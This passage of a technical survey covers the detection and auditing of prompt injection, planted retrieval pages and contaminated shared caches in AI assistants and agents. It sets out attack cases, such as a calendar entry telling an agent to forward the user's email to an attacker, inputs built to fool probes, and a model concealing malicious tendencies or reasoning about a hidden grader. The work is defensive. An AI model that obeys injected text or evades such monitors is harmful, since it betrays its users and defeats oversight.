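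An operator who wants to remove planted pages can use a detector that finds them, but an auditor who has to explain a wrong answer needs to know whether those pages influenced it. A detector that scores well at finding planted pages may not be able to tell whether they influenced the answer.

### Shortcuts, new applications and new attacks

Training fits a probe to whatever separates the examples with attacks from those without, which may have little to do with the attack itself. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, showed this on six open models in AgentDojo, a simulation of agents that handle banking, office work, Slack and travel. In the usual test, attacks arrive at predictable points and make the text longer. A classifier given only seven numbers about the conversation's position and length, with no access to the model,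 reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98.

They then compared each attack with its clean twin, the same moment in the same task without the injection. At a threshold of 0.5, ordinary probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like attacks. Adding clean twins and harmless notices to the training data cut these rates to 17% and 11%. Ren and colleagues' balanced pairs are closer to clean twins because they use the same questions with and without planted text, but they don't include an honest page that resembles a planted one.

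It is also hard to set a threshold that works in new applications. Kale and Vishwanath set one that flagged 1% of ordinary tool outputs in the training applications. In new applications, their improved probe flagged 1% to 7% of ordinary outputs, depending on the model, and caught a median of 82% of successful attacks, down from 95% in the training applications. A simple word-count filter trained on the same data caught 100% of successful attacks in the training applications but only 38% in new ones. So the internal states were not needed to detect attacks in the training applications, but they helped the threshold work in new ones.

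David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested probes on collections of attacks left out of the training data. Fomin had earlier found that AUC is 8 to 16 points lower on this kind of test than on ordinary ones. In the new study, adding a short instruction that asked the model to classify the input raised AUC by up to about 4 points, and the arbitrary labels "A" and "B" worked almost as well as "malicious" and "benign". The system deletes the instruction's cache after the probe has read it, so the instruction doesn't affect the customer's answer.

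Hidden states, like embeddings, are specific to one model, so if the shop replaces its generator, it has to collect new hidden states and retrain the probe.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the shop's assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are poisoned. A monitor that catches 95% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate raises 95 true alerts. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 requests, which adds 9,999 false alerts. Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts, or about 0.94%, are true.

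In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests is poisoned, the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{t\pi}{t\pi + f(1 - \pi)}.$$

Raising $t$ to 100% would add only five true alerts. To make half the alerts real, the shop would have to cut false alarms to about one in 10,500 clean requests. Published tests are usually too small to establish a rate that low. RevPRAG's data had 1,500 clean cases per collection, and even if none of them raised a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.2%, or 2,000 false alerts per million requests.

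The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how common attacks are. Kale and Vishwanath assume that 1% of tool outputs carry an attack, and at that rate about 49% of the same monitor's alerts would be real. The false-alarm rate can also vary widely. In *BASIS*, the text filter PromptGuard flagged 4% of clean inputs on one task and 92% on another.

The usual solution is to send flagged requests to a slower second check. Kale and Vishwanath assume that this check takes one second per request, so the 10,094 alerts would take less than three hours of computing. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about 840 hours. If the second check also caught 95% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, about 90 true and 100 false alerts would remain.

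When a monitor raises an alert, the second check is often a language model that reads the conversation. If someone else's text has contaminated a shared cache, the victim's conversation shows no sign of it, so this check would probably dismiss a correct alert.

The shop could get more from the monitor by running it only on requests that drew complaints. In the earlier example, contamination caused about 32% of complaints about a "no". If the monitor performed equally well on those requests, about 98% of its alerts would be correct. It might do worse, because the other complaints are about ordinary mistakes, and a detector trained like RevPRAG has had no training examples of clean requests that ended in wrong answers. The shop would also need the activations from the original request, which a replay may not reproduce.

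### Turning activations into words

An alert consists of a score, which gives an analyst nothing to read. Several recent methods try to describe an activation in words. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced one called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They measured how a small change to a hidden state at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer at that token and later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix $J_\ell$. The lens then skips the remaining layers:

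$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix the model normally uses to score its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that this state tends to make the model say, now or later.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read suspicious search results, and the lens showed that it had internally flagged them as a prompt injection. This example is an illustration and has no error rate. Gurnee and colleagues also have evidence that the model uses some of the states the lens finds. When they removed states related to being in a test, malicious tendencies could appear that the model had otherwise concealed. They note that the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token and gives mostly unreadable results in about the first third of the layers.

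Gupta and Tembey built a detector from the lens. Its overall AUC was 0.81 on Qwen and 0.71 on Gemma. On attacks that succeeded against Gemma, its AUC was 0.52, almost exactly chance, even though this version could also read states from the response.

Another approach is to train a language model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about activations. An analyst could ask it whether the state contains a return deadline. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, report that their oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing benchmarks. But oracles can miss information that is there, so a "no" doesn't prove that a concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), four oracles had to identify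 which of 20 secret words a model was hiding. All four beat the one-in-twenty rate of guessing, so they got at least some information from the activations.

In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in ordinary English, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original, and users often treat a close match as a sign that the description is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) questions how much the match shows about individual claims in the description, because the training objective does not require those claims to be faithful.

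Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one released system by using the rebuilding model to judge which of two descriptions better fitted an activation. The true description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat versions with one false claim only 60.2% of the time (n = 35, standard error 6.7 points), which is compatible with guessing. For the shop, a description that mentions a laptop return is probably about the right conversation, but the analyst shouldn't rely on it to distinguish 14 days from 7. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, report a training method that curbs the growth of such invented details.

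*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides the most direct test for auditing. In it, Qwen3 8B identified a writer's native language better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. The more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the descriptions could add less.

One of Bazzani and Mossing's tests resembles the shop auditor's problem. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the correct option, then one with the mark beside a wrong option. When it chose a wrong answer, a judge had to decide from the description whether the mark had caused the mistake. Scores rose during the first 100 rounds of training, but neither more training nor any of the researchers' improvements raised them further. Bazzani and Mossing suggest activations may contain little information about what the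 model would have done with a different prompt. They also cite a study in which several activation-based methods, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

Researchers already use these autoencoders to audit models before release. Bazzani and Mossing report a case from the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned. Such a lead is worth investigating, but it doesn't give an error rate. Describing every token of a long transcript takes too much compute, so an auditor has to choose where to look.

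### Who can use these monitors

These methods all require access to the model's internals, so a shop that rents a closed model can't run them itself, but the model's host can. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic runs probes for prompt injection on tool outputs in many of its products. Such a probe might miss the supplier's page, because the page makes a false claim about returns but doesn't tell the model to do anything.

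Kale and Vishwanath cite evidence that attackers who know about a probe can design inputs whose hidden states look harmless, but they didn't test their own probe against such attackers.

Even after a correct alert, the auditor still has to find the cause. If the monitor flags Tuesday's laptop request, the cause could be a planted page, an earlier turn of the chat or a cache filled by another customer's request. D-SCAN can at least identify the document that received the most attention, but if the cache is contaminated, that document might be the shop's own returns policy.

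## Replaying a request and comparing the results

An auditor can narrow down the possible causes of a wrong "no" by rerunning the request from its logged text with every cache empty. If the model now assigns its original answer a low probability, something outside the logged text probably influenced that answer. If the answer is still as likely as before, the cause is probably in the text, and the auditor can look for it by removing one piece at a time.

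### The replay audit

The auditor loads the model version that produced the answer, with the same numerical precision and settings, into a fresh process. That process must have no stored keys and values, no semantic cache and no saved compression vectors. Otherwise, it could reuse a contaminated entry and reproduce the attacker's answer.

An auditor can replay a request from the customer's question or from the finished prompt in the log. Starting from the question repeats the search, which may return different passages for harmless reasons. A replay from the prompt tests only the generator, and the auditor can then check the earlier stages separately, for instance by running the compressor on the logged passages and comparing its output with the text in the prompt.

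In the replay, the auditor's program appends the original answer to the prompt, and the model reads both in one pass instead of writing a new answer. This gives the probability of each answer token given the tokens before it. According to *DiFR*, reading often processes tokens three to five times faster than writing. Reusing the original answer also keeps the two runs comparable, because one different word early in a new answer could change everything after it.

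Let $y_1, \dots, y_T$ be the answer's tokens. Let $p_{\text{served}}(y_t)$ be the probability of a token when the model wrote the answer, and $p_{\text{clean}}(y_t)$ its probability in the replay. A simple measure of the difference is

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log p_{\text{served}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{clean}}(y_t)\big].$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The table works this out for an invented answer of three tokens.

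| Token | Probability when served | Probability in replay | Difference in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 3.81 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Mean | | | 1.44 |

The whole answer had a probability of 0.684 when served and 0.009 in the replay, so the original state made it 76 times as likely. If the two states had been identical, $D$ would have been zero even for an unlikely answer, because the two probabilities would have been equal.

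The first token accounts for 88% of the total. In a 50-token answer where only the word "No" was affected, the same difference of 3.81 would give a mean of 0.08. An auditor should therefore look at the largest single difference as well as the mean.

### What the log has to contain

The log must include $p_{\text{served}}$ for every answer token, recorded when the model writes the token, because the state that produced this probability may no longer exist by the time of the replay. At four bytes per number, the values for a 22-token answer take up 88 bytes. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a larger log containing the model's scores at each choice of token or internal route, and estimates that this takes about one kilobyte per token even for the largest open models.

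The log also needs the exact, unredacted tokens of the prompt and answer, and the model's version, precision and decoding settings. It should record probabilities before the decoder filters out unlikely tokens, because filtering could give a token a replay probability of zero, which would make $D$ infinite.

Without $p_{\text{served}}$, the auditor can still see that the replay gives "No" a probability of 2%. But a clean system would also answer "No" 2% of the time, so the auditor can't tell from this alone whether an attack or chance produced the answer. The random seed, the starting value from which a program generates its random numbers, can help if the operator logged it.

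DiFR's method for this, Token-DiFR, applies to decoders that add random noise to each token's score and pick the highest total. With the same seed, the replay adds the same noise. For the original token $t^*$ and the replay's preferred token $\hat t$, the margin is

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + \tau g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + \tau g_{t^*}),$$

where $\ell$ is the model's score for a token in the replay, $g$ is the noise and $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how much the noise matters.

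Suppose the replay gives "Yes" a probability of 98% and "No" 2%, so the score for "Yes" is 3.89 higher. If the logged seed adds 0.4 to "Yes" and 1.2 to "No" at temperature 1, "Yes" still wins by 3.09. A clean model would have written "Yes" with that seed, so an unlucky draw does not explain the original "No". If it had been an unlucky draw, the seed would have added over 3.89 more to "No" than to "Yes", the replay would also have chosen "No", and the margin would have been zero. In principle, an auditor could therefore classify each complaint about a "No" individually instead of relying on the overall share that attacks cause.

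Replaying a request requires the model's weights, as does monitoring its hidden states, so an organization that uses a closed model through a provider has to ask the provider to run the replay.

### Why honest replays differ

Honest replays differ slightly because rounding depends on the hardware and on the other requests in the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the number of requests in a batch changes how the software splits up long sums. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Simon Willison (2025), concludes that this variation in batch size is the main reason nearly all hosted models are nondeterministic.

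These small differences can produce visibly different text. In an experiment that DiFR cites, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3 235B the same input 1,000 times and got 80 distinct outputs, although the decoder always took the most probable token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that reasoning models are especially sensitive, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

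Some of the noise is systematic. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that identifies the serving software and hardware from a model's responses to specially crafted prompts. So if the auditor replays a request on different software or hardware, repeating the replay won't average out the resulting difference.

Quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory, usually causes larger changes than reordering sums. If the host uses 8-bit keys and values and the auditor uses 16-bit ones, they run different computations. The auditor should match the host's precision or decide beforehand how large a difference to tolerate.

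An operator can also remove much of the noise at its source by using batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order however many requests share the batch. These routines are slower. *LLM-42* (2026) found that using them for a whole batch of 11 requests, only one of which needed a repeatable result, cut throughput by 56%, to about 415 tokens per second. *CoRun* (2026) argues that full batch invariance is stricter than necessary and gets repeatable results mainly through scheduling and padding.

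A clean replay needs a deterministic scheduler and cache as well as repeatable arithmetic, because the scheduler and cache determine what the arithmetic routines receive (*Vosti*, 2026). Even then, a deterministic server with a contaminated cache could give the same wrong answer every time. But in a system that normally recomputes everything or matches whole prefixes, determinism would make replay much more sensitive, because even a tiny difference would need an explanation.

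### Checking a host despite the noise

Most replay methods address a different problem from the shop's. They are meant to let customers check that a host ran the model it promised and didn't substitute cheaper weights or add a hidden instruction.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the host saves a fingerprint of the last layer's hidden state. The fingerprint keeps the 128 largest values, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. It takes 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, while the full hidden states take 262 kilobytes. The checker recomputes the state in one pass and compares the values' exponents (the power of two in each number) and remaining digits. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents disagree or if the digits differ too much.

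Honest runs had at most 28 disagreements across different graphics processors and attention software. When the host secretly added an instruction to the prompt, every run had at least 67. One of these instructions was just "Always praise tacos." TOPLOC made no errors in the tests of changed models, prompts and precision, but Ong and colleagues say that minor prompt changes are much harder to detect and that only a narrow margin separates 8-bit runs from 16-bit runs.

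TOPLOC has also been useful outside the laboratory. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) trained a model on computers belonging to untrusted participants, and its checkers verified work up to 100 times faster than participants generated it. The checkers could also check random batches, since participants didn't know which ones would be chosen.

DiFR tested its methods on three models, with about a million output tokens for each configuration. When the seeds matched, an honest host and the checker agreed on more than 98% of tokens. Token-DiFR, which needs no fingerprint, detected 4-bit quantisation of the model almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect 8-bit keys and values, because most tokens were the same with or without this change.

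DiFR's other method, Activation-DiFR, multiplies a hidden state $a$ by a random matrix $P$ to get a short fingerprint $f = Pa$, which the checker compares with one it computes itself. It detected 4-bit quantisation with two tokens. On matched hardware, it detected 8-bit keys and values with less than one byte per token. With Qwen3 30B on different processors, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach an AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 32. DiFR measured AUC only over false-alarm rates up to 1%, which is stricter than an ordinary AUC.

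These results depend on which differences the auditor accepts as honest. One implementation of Qwen3 30B deviated about as much as 8-bit keys and values did, so DiFR left it out of the main comparison. An auditor who included it would have needed a looser threshold and might have missed more real faults.

A dishonest host might also prepare false records once it knows what the auditor will check. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) has the host commit to a record of its model's internal features before the auditor sends a query. The commitment takes 224 bytes per request and adds at most 2.1% overhead when requests run in batches of 32, and 18.5% when they run one at a time. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies the same order to fine-tuning, with the provider sealing its records before the auditor chooses which training steps to recompute.

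### Contaminated caches remain an untested case

Nobody appears to have tested these methods on a cache contaminated by another customer's text. DiFR tested lower-precision caches, and Ong and colleagues left cache compression for future work. Any claim that these methods would detect HijackKV or R²ECAP is therefore an inference.

TOPLOC's test with hidden instructions comes closest to testing for a contaminated cache, because in both cases text missing from the checker's copy of the prompt influences the answer. But in the TOPLOC test, the model could attend to the hidden instruction throughout the answer, whereas a contaminated cache carries only the missing text's effect on a reused passage. A fingerprint of the last layer might also miss a small but important change. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes tampering in which small changes at each layer add up to a different answer but still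 pass TOPLOC's check.

The paired texts from Zhu and colleagues and the cache-swap test from Dobre and colleagues give more direct evidence that contamination changes the probabilities a replay would compare. Neither study set a detection threshold or measured false alarms on ordinary traffic.

False alarms could be the main problem with position-independent caches, because cache reuse changed some answers even without an attack in the HijackKV tests by Zhang and colleagues. A threshold set on requests without reuse could therefore flag much of the system's normal traffic.

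An operator could check whether ordinary cache reuse explains a suspicious answer by replaying the request twice, once with empty caches and once with caches computed from each passage alone. If the original answer were improbable in both replays, ordinary reuse would be a less likely explanation. The comparison would still need testing, because ordinary requests fill real caches with passages processed after many different texts, and neither replay reproduces those conditions.

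A version of this check could also run during generation. *VeriCache* (2026) drafts several tokens from a compressed cache and then checks them in one pass against the full cache. This corrects errors caused by compression but would probably not remove contamination already in the full cache. Checking against a freshly computed cache would address that, but it would repeat the computation that reuse was meant to save.

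Random spot checks work well for catching a host that always runs the wrong model, because every answer is affected, but less well for catching a rare attack. DiFR simulated a related problem with a bug that picked 1% of tokens at random from the two most likely. On Qwen3 30B, the average margin failed to separate runs with the bug from runs without it, but a summary that gave more weight to rare, large deviations worked well. For the shop, replaying the requests behind complaints would probably be a better use of computing time than averaging over random traffic.

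### Finding the cause by changing the input

If the replay reproduces the "no", the auditor can make counterfactual reruns, which change one input and leave the rest alone. For a context $C$ and an answer $y$, the effect of piece $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \log P(y \mid C) - \log P(y \mid C \text{ without } i).$$

Suppose "no" has a probability of 94% with all five passages and 3% without the supplier's page. The page's effect is then $\log(0.94/0.03)$, or about 3.4 nats. Removing a passage also shortens the prompt and may remove useful facts. Replacing the passage with a harmless one of similar length keeps the prompt about as long, but the replacement can have its own influence.

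Removing one piece at a time takes $n$ reruns for $n$ pieces, plus the original run. Removing each pair takes another $n(n-1)/2$ reruns. With 20 passages, that is 20 reruns for single passages, 190 for pairs, and over a million for all combinations.

Removing one passage at a time takes the least compute, but it fails when either of two planted passages is enough to change the answer. Suppose the assistant answers "no" 94% of the time if it reads either passage or both, and 2% of the time if it reads neither. Removing only one leaves the rate at 94%, so each passage appears to have no effect. Removing both lowers the rate to 2%, which reveals their influence.

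Random removal can find such pairs without trying every combination. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, removed random subsets of the context, measured the probability of the original answer each time and fitted a linear model,

$$\log\frac{P(y \mid s)}{1 - P(y \mid s)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if piece $i$ stayed in and 0 otherwise. A large weight $w_i$ marks a piece that made the answer more likely. In the two-passage example, each passage matters only when the other is absent. If each stays in half the time, its average effect is 46 percentage points, which is easy to see.

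More duplicates make this harder. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question. If any one of the five is enough to produce the attacker's answer, removing a given text changes the answer only when the other four are also absent, which happens in one in 16 random subsets. Its average effect is therefore less than six percentage points. With 32 random reruns, there is about a 36% chance that none removes all five texts, in which case the answer never changes. Removing passages in groups, such as everything from one supplier or everything indexed in the past week, could find the attack with far fewer reruns.

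The auditor should replay the request with empty caches before removing any passages. If "no" is already improbable in that replay, removing passages can't explain why the assistant originally gave that answer. In that case, the auditor needs to test the stored states, if the operator still has them, for example by recomputing one cached passage at a time.

### AgentSentry: reruns before an agent acts

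An agent may respond with an action that is hard to undo, such as sending an email. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactual reruns to check such actions in advance. Whenever a tool returns text, the system pauses before the agent acts on it. It then saves the state and makes up to four trial runs, in which the agent can propose actions but not carry them out.

The trial runs combine two versions of the user's request with two versions of the returned text. One request is the real one. The other is a fixed probe that asks the model whether the returned text is trying to control the agent. The text appears as received and again without the sentences that the probe identified as instructions. For a proposed action $a$, the main score is

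$$S^L = \hat p(a \mid \text{real request, original text}) - \hat p(a \mid \text{real request, cleaned text}),$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of trial runs that propose $a$. The experiments used one run per condition, so the main score is 1 if the action disappears after cleaning and 0 if it remains.

AgentSentry raises an alarm if cleaning removes both the pending action and the one the probe drew out. It also checks for a gradual shift over three steps and an earlier suspicious action that reappears. After an alarm, it continues the task with the cleaned text instead of stopping.

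In one test, a user asked an agent to schedule lunch, and a calendar entry contained instructions to forward the user's email to an attacker. The agent's first two proposals, to look up a contact and create the event, stayed the same when the request was replayed with cleaned content. Its third proposal, to read the user's unread email, did not appear in the cleaned replay, and AgentSentry blocked it. The agent then finished scheduling lunch.

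The table shows each defence's range of results on AgentDojo across GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-Max. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves. MELON reruns the agent with the user's request masked, CausalArmor removes parts of the context to measure their influence, and AttriGuard reruns each proposed tool call with a weakened version of the outside content.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed under attack | Harmless tasks disrupted |
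|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26–39% | 40–58% | 0% |
| MELON | 1–2% | 28–41% | 14–24% |
| CausalArmor | 12–13% | 48–56% | 45–66% |
| AttriGuard | 2–7% | 68–75% | 21–26% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 72–82% | 2–5% |

AgentSentry stopped all 949 attacks on each model, but the true success rate of similar attacks could still be as high as 0.39%. Two of the three models are several years old, and most of the tasks were short. On a separate set of 96 longer tasks, 11 attacks succeeded. These included instructions that took effect many steps later or were spread over several sources. AgentSentry also intervened in 9 of 96 harmless versions of these tasks.

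On attacked tasks, AgentSentry roughly doubled the average number of model calls, from 4.5 to 9.6, and the time, from 26 to 50 seconds. On harmless tasks, calls rose from 4.5 to 8.0 and the number of tokens rose by a factor of 2.5. AgentSentry adds fewer than four calls per step because it reuses results when it can, for example when there is nothing to clean.

With only one run per condition, an action could also disappear because of ordinary variation rather than cleaning. In a smaller study with the OpenClaw agent, AgentSentry raised an alarm in 113 of 120 attacked tasks and 2 of 60 harmless ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute one of the seven missed attacks to variation between runs.

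False facts are harder for AgentSentry to catch than hidden commands. In a test of attacks designed to evade it, 19 worked on the undefended agent and two still worked against AgentSentry. Both supplied a false recipient as ordinary-looking data. The probe checks for text that tries to control the agent, so it would probably leave in place a supplier's claim that opened laptops can't be returned. Rerunning the request without the page that contains the claim could still reveal its effect.

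AgentSentry doesn't need access to the model's internals, so a shop could use it with a hosted model. But its trial runs change only the text and leave any caches as they are. If the host reused a contaminated cache of the returns policy in every run, the wrong answer could appear each time, and the comparison would show no difference.

### What a replay can reveal about each kind of gap

How much a replay can reveal depends on what the log is missing. If a conversation's cache kept the influence of deleted reasoning, replaying the request from the remaining text should make the wrong answer less likely. That would show that something else had influenced the answer, but not what it was. If the log kept only the address of a retrieved page, the auditor can't rebuild the prompt. Using the current page might change the answer from "no" to "yes", but this could also happen if the supplier had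 honestly corrected the page.

If a record is unlinked, replaying Tuesday's request can show that its own log doesn't explain the answer. The auditor can then test each earlier request by running it in a fresh system, keeping the cache it creates, and running Tuesday's request again. If "no" becomes likely after Monday's request with the pasted paragraph, that request is a likely cause. Semantic caches are simpler to check. The auditor can turn the cache off, rerun the request, and compare the new answer with the one the customer received, without needing token probabilities.

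A replay reproduces the influence of an unreadable record. If a dull product review in the logged prompt pushes the model towards "no", it will do so again, and $D$ will be close to zero. The same is true of a planted supplier's page that anyone can read, so a close match doesn't mean the answer was free of manipulation. The auditor has to remove or replace the review or page to measure its effect. Even a large effect doesn't prove bad intent, since the shop's genuine returns policy should have one too.

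## Recording which inputs shaped each stored state

If a replay with empty caches shows that something outside Tuesday's log influenced the "no", the auditor may still have a week of earlier requests to test. The search would be much shorter if the stored cache came with its lineage, a record of every input that contributed to it, including any the system has since deleted. Each answer's log would list the stored states the model used, and the auditor could look up the lineage of each one.

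### How labels spread

Every original input, such as a document, a message or an image, gets an identifier when it enters the system. A state's label is a set of these identifiers. When the pipeline computes a new state $S$ from $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the new label is the union of the old ones:

$$L(S) = L(s_1) \cup L(s_2) \cup \dots \cup L(s_n).$$

On Monday, a stranger pastes a paragraph $p$ ahead of the shop's returns policy $d$. The model attends to the paragraph while it computes the policy's keys and values, so the cache entry gets the label $\{p, d\}$. On Tuesday, another customer asks question $q$, and the prompt contains a review $r$ followed by the cached policy. Leaving out the system's standing instructions, the answer's label is

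$$\{q\} \cup \{r\} \cup \{p, d\} = \{q, r, p, d\}.$$

Nothing in Tuesday's prompt has the identifier $p$, so the auditor looks it up and finds Monday's request, whose record was previously unlinked. Even if the shop never logged the paragraph's text, the label shows that an input is missing from the logs and when it arrived. A developer could also use this information to link Monday's and Tuesday's traces, which tracing libraries allow but don't do automatically.

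Labels also show how far an input may have spread. Suppose Tuesday's prompt has the warranty terms $w$ after the policy, and the system caches them for the first time. Their label is $\{r, p, d, w\}$, so on Wednesday a customer who asks only about the warranty could get an answer with a trace of Monday's paragraph. The attacks on shared caches did not test this second step, but it is plausible because Kontonis and colleagues could still read some digits of a deleted passcode from the cache of the second summary after it.

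Recomputing the whole policy from its text alone removes $p$ from the label, but recomputing a fifth of its tokens doesn't, because the recomputed tokens still attend to old ones.

An auditor can search with just a set of identifiers, but to replay the process and rebuild the warranty's cache, the auditor also has to know the order of the inputs and which tokens the system recomputed. A more useful record therefore lists each state's immediate inputs in order, and a program follows those links back to assemble the full label when needed.

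### When a label names everything

A label lists everything that could have influenced a state, which may be far more than what actually did. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) apply the union rule to the people who can write to a document. If A, B and C can edit one text and B, C and D can edit another, any of the four could have contributed to a text that combines the two. Their system, FIDES, gives a language model's response the labels of everything the model received, because nobody can yet track precisely which inputs mattered. The researchers acknowledge that this may be overly conservative.

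According to the 2025 paper *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, the union rule causes label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with the label "everything". If each stored state combines three earlier ones with no inputs in common, a label lists 243 inputs after five steps and 59,049 after ten. In a system with 50,000 inputs, labels would therefore list every input at the tenth step and would no longer narrow an auditor's search of the log.

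Labels would grow longer in some parts of a pipeline than in others. A cache that the shop computes from the policy alone always has a label with one identifier. An assistant that reads its old notes while writing new ones would soon produce notes with very long labels.

FIDES slows the spread by keeping untrusted tool results in variables that the main model can pass along without reading. If a task requires reading a variable, a second model without access to tools reads it, and the system can restrict that model's output to a fixed format such as yes or no. This works well against hidden commands, since a yes or no can't contain an email address or an instruction. It wouldn't protect the laptop customer, because the answer the attacker wants to change, to "Can I return it?", is itself a yes or no.

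Another approach shortens labels by identifying which inputs mattered. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which messages influenced a response, then regenerates the response from only those messages. The shorter label is then correct, though this requires another run. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still treats separating the influence of different sources inside a model as a research challenge.

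Long labels do more harm to a system that blocks actions automatically than to an audit. If every label includes an untrusted source, the system can only block everything or nothing. An auditor can start with the text from outsiders that the label lists, newest first, and test each piece with a counterfactual rerun.

### Designs that label text

Several research groups have proposed lineage records for AI systems, most of which label text. Costa and colleagues built FIDES, which labels messages, tool results and variables. When they tested it on AgentDojo with suitable policies enforced, it stopped every prompt injection. With those policies and GPT-4o, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent with the same kind of labels.

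*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* presents FlowSeal, a 2026 design that aims to prevent leaks of private data. When an agent writes a summary, FlowSeal registers the summary as a derived record with the labels of all its sources. A secret therefore keeps its label even if the summary completely rewords it.

Labels usually disappear when a session ends, which is a problem for assistants with long-term memory. NeuroTaint, a tool described in *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), saves the labels as metadata beside each memory entry and restores them when the agent retrieves the entry. In one example, an agent stores a confidential sales forecast on day 1 and copies it into a report on day 4. FIDES misses the connection because its labels ended with the first session, but NeuroTaint traces the report back to the original document. The planted notes in Pulipaka and colleagues'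 experiments had no such link.

NeuroTaint also checks whether a source in the label had any effect. It first looks for text in the agent's later action that was copied or reworded from the source. If it finds none, it gives a language model the history with the source replaced by neutral text and has the model predict whether the agent would still have taken the action. This takes less computation than rerunning the agent but is less reliable. The second check is necessary because, as the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out, unsafe behaviour can come from influence as well as content. For example, the stranger's paragraph can lead the assistant to answer "no" even if the answer repeats none of the paragraph's words.

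On 400 scenarios, half of which had a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action, NeuroTaint had an $F_1$ score of 0.928 and FIDES had 0.522. Cai and colleagues designed these scenarios around the kinds of flow NeuroTaint handles, and FIDES treats any path from source to action as a flow. The two tools performed almost equally on InjecAgent, an existing benchmark that tests only whether an action was unsafe. NeuroTaint's recall was lowest on Mem0, a memory system, where it found seven of ten real flows.

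NeuroTaint uses logs of tool calls, memory operations and the agent's written reasoning. These logs don't record the reuse of a key-value cache, so NeuroTaint would not connect Monday's paragraph to Tuesday's answer.

### Designs that label caches

Sarker, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *[AAFLOW+] Stateful Operator Abstraction with Zero-Copy Distributed KV Cache Orchestration*, treat a cache as an object that agents can copy, branch and pass around. Each object has a lineage field that records how the system produced the cache, for example by reading a prompt or copying another cache, but not whose text was in the prompt. A clean cache of the returns policy and a contaminated one could therefore have the same lineage entry. The compatibility test for two caches compares only the model, its configuration and the token positions.

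*Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a tested lineage record for caches. Large operators often add a shared store so that many servers can reuse one another's caches. Song and colleagues found that such stores may look up entries by their tokens and a rough description of the model, which omits distinctions that each server makes locally. A server can then load a cache that a different version of the model computed. One test, which involved no attacker, used two adapters (small sets of extra weights that customise a model) that had learned opposite labels for film reviews. When one adapter was used with the other's cache, its accuracy fell from 94% to 64%.

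Their rule is that if two configurations $c_1$ and $c_2$ give different keys and values for the same tokens $x$, the store must file them under different lookup keys:

$$KV(x, c_1) \neq KV(x, c_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Key}(x, c_1) \neq \text{Key}(x, c_2).$$

They added five items to the lookup key: the adapter, the weight precision, the model version, the cache's number format and the customer's salt. In vLLM and SGLang, this stopped all the unsafe reuse they had identified and added no measurable delay. Storage grew in proportion to the number of configurations, from 214 MB for one to 856 MB for four.

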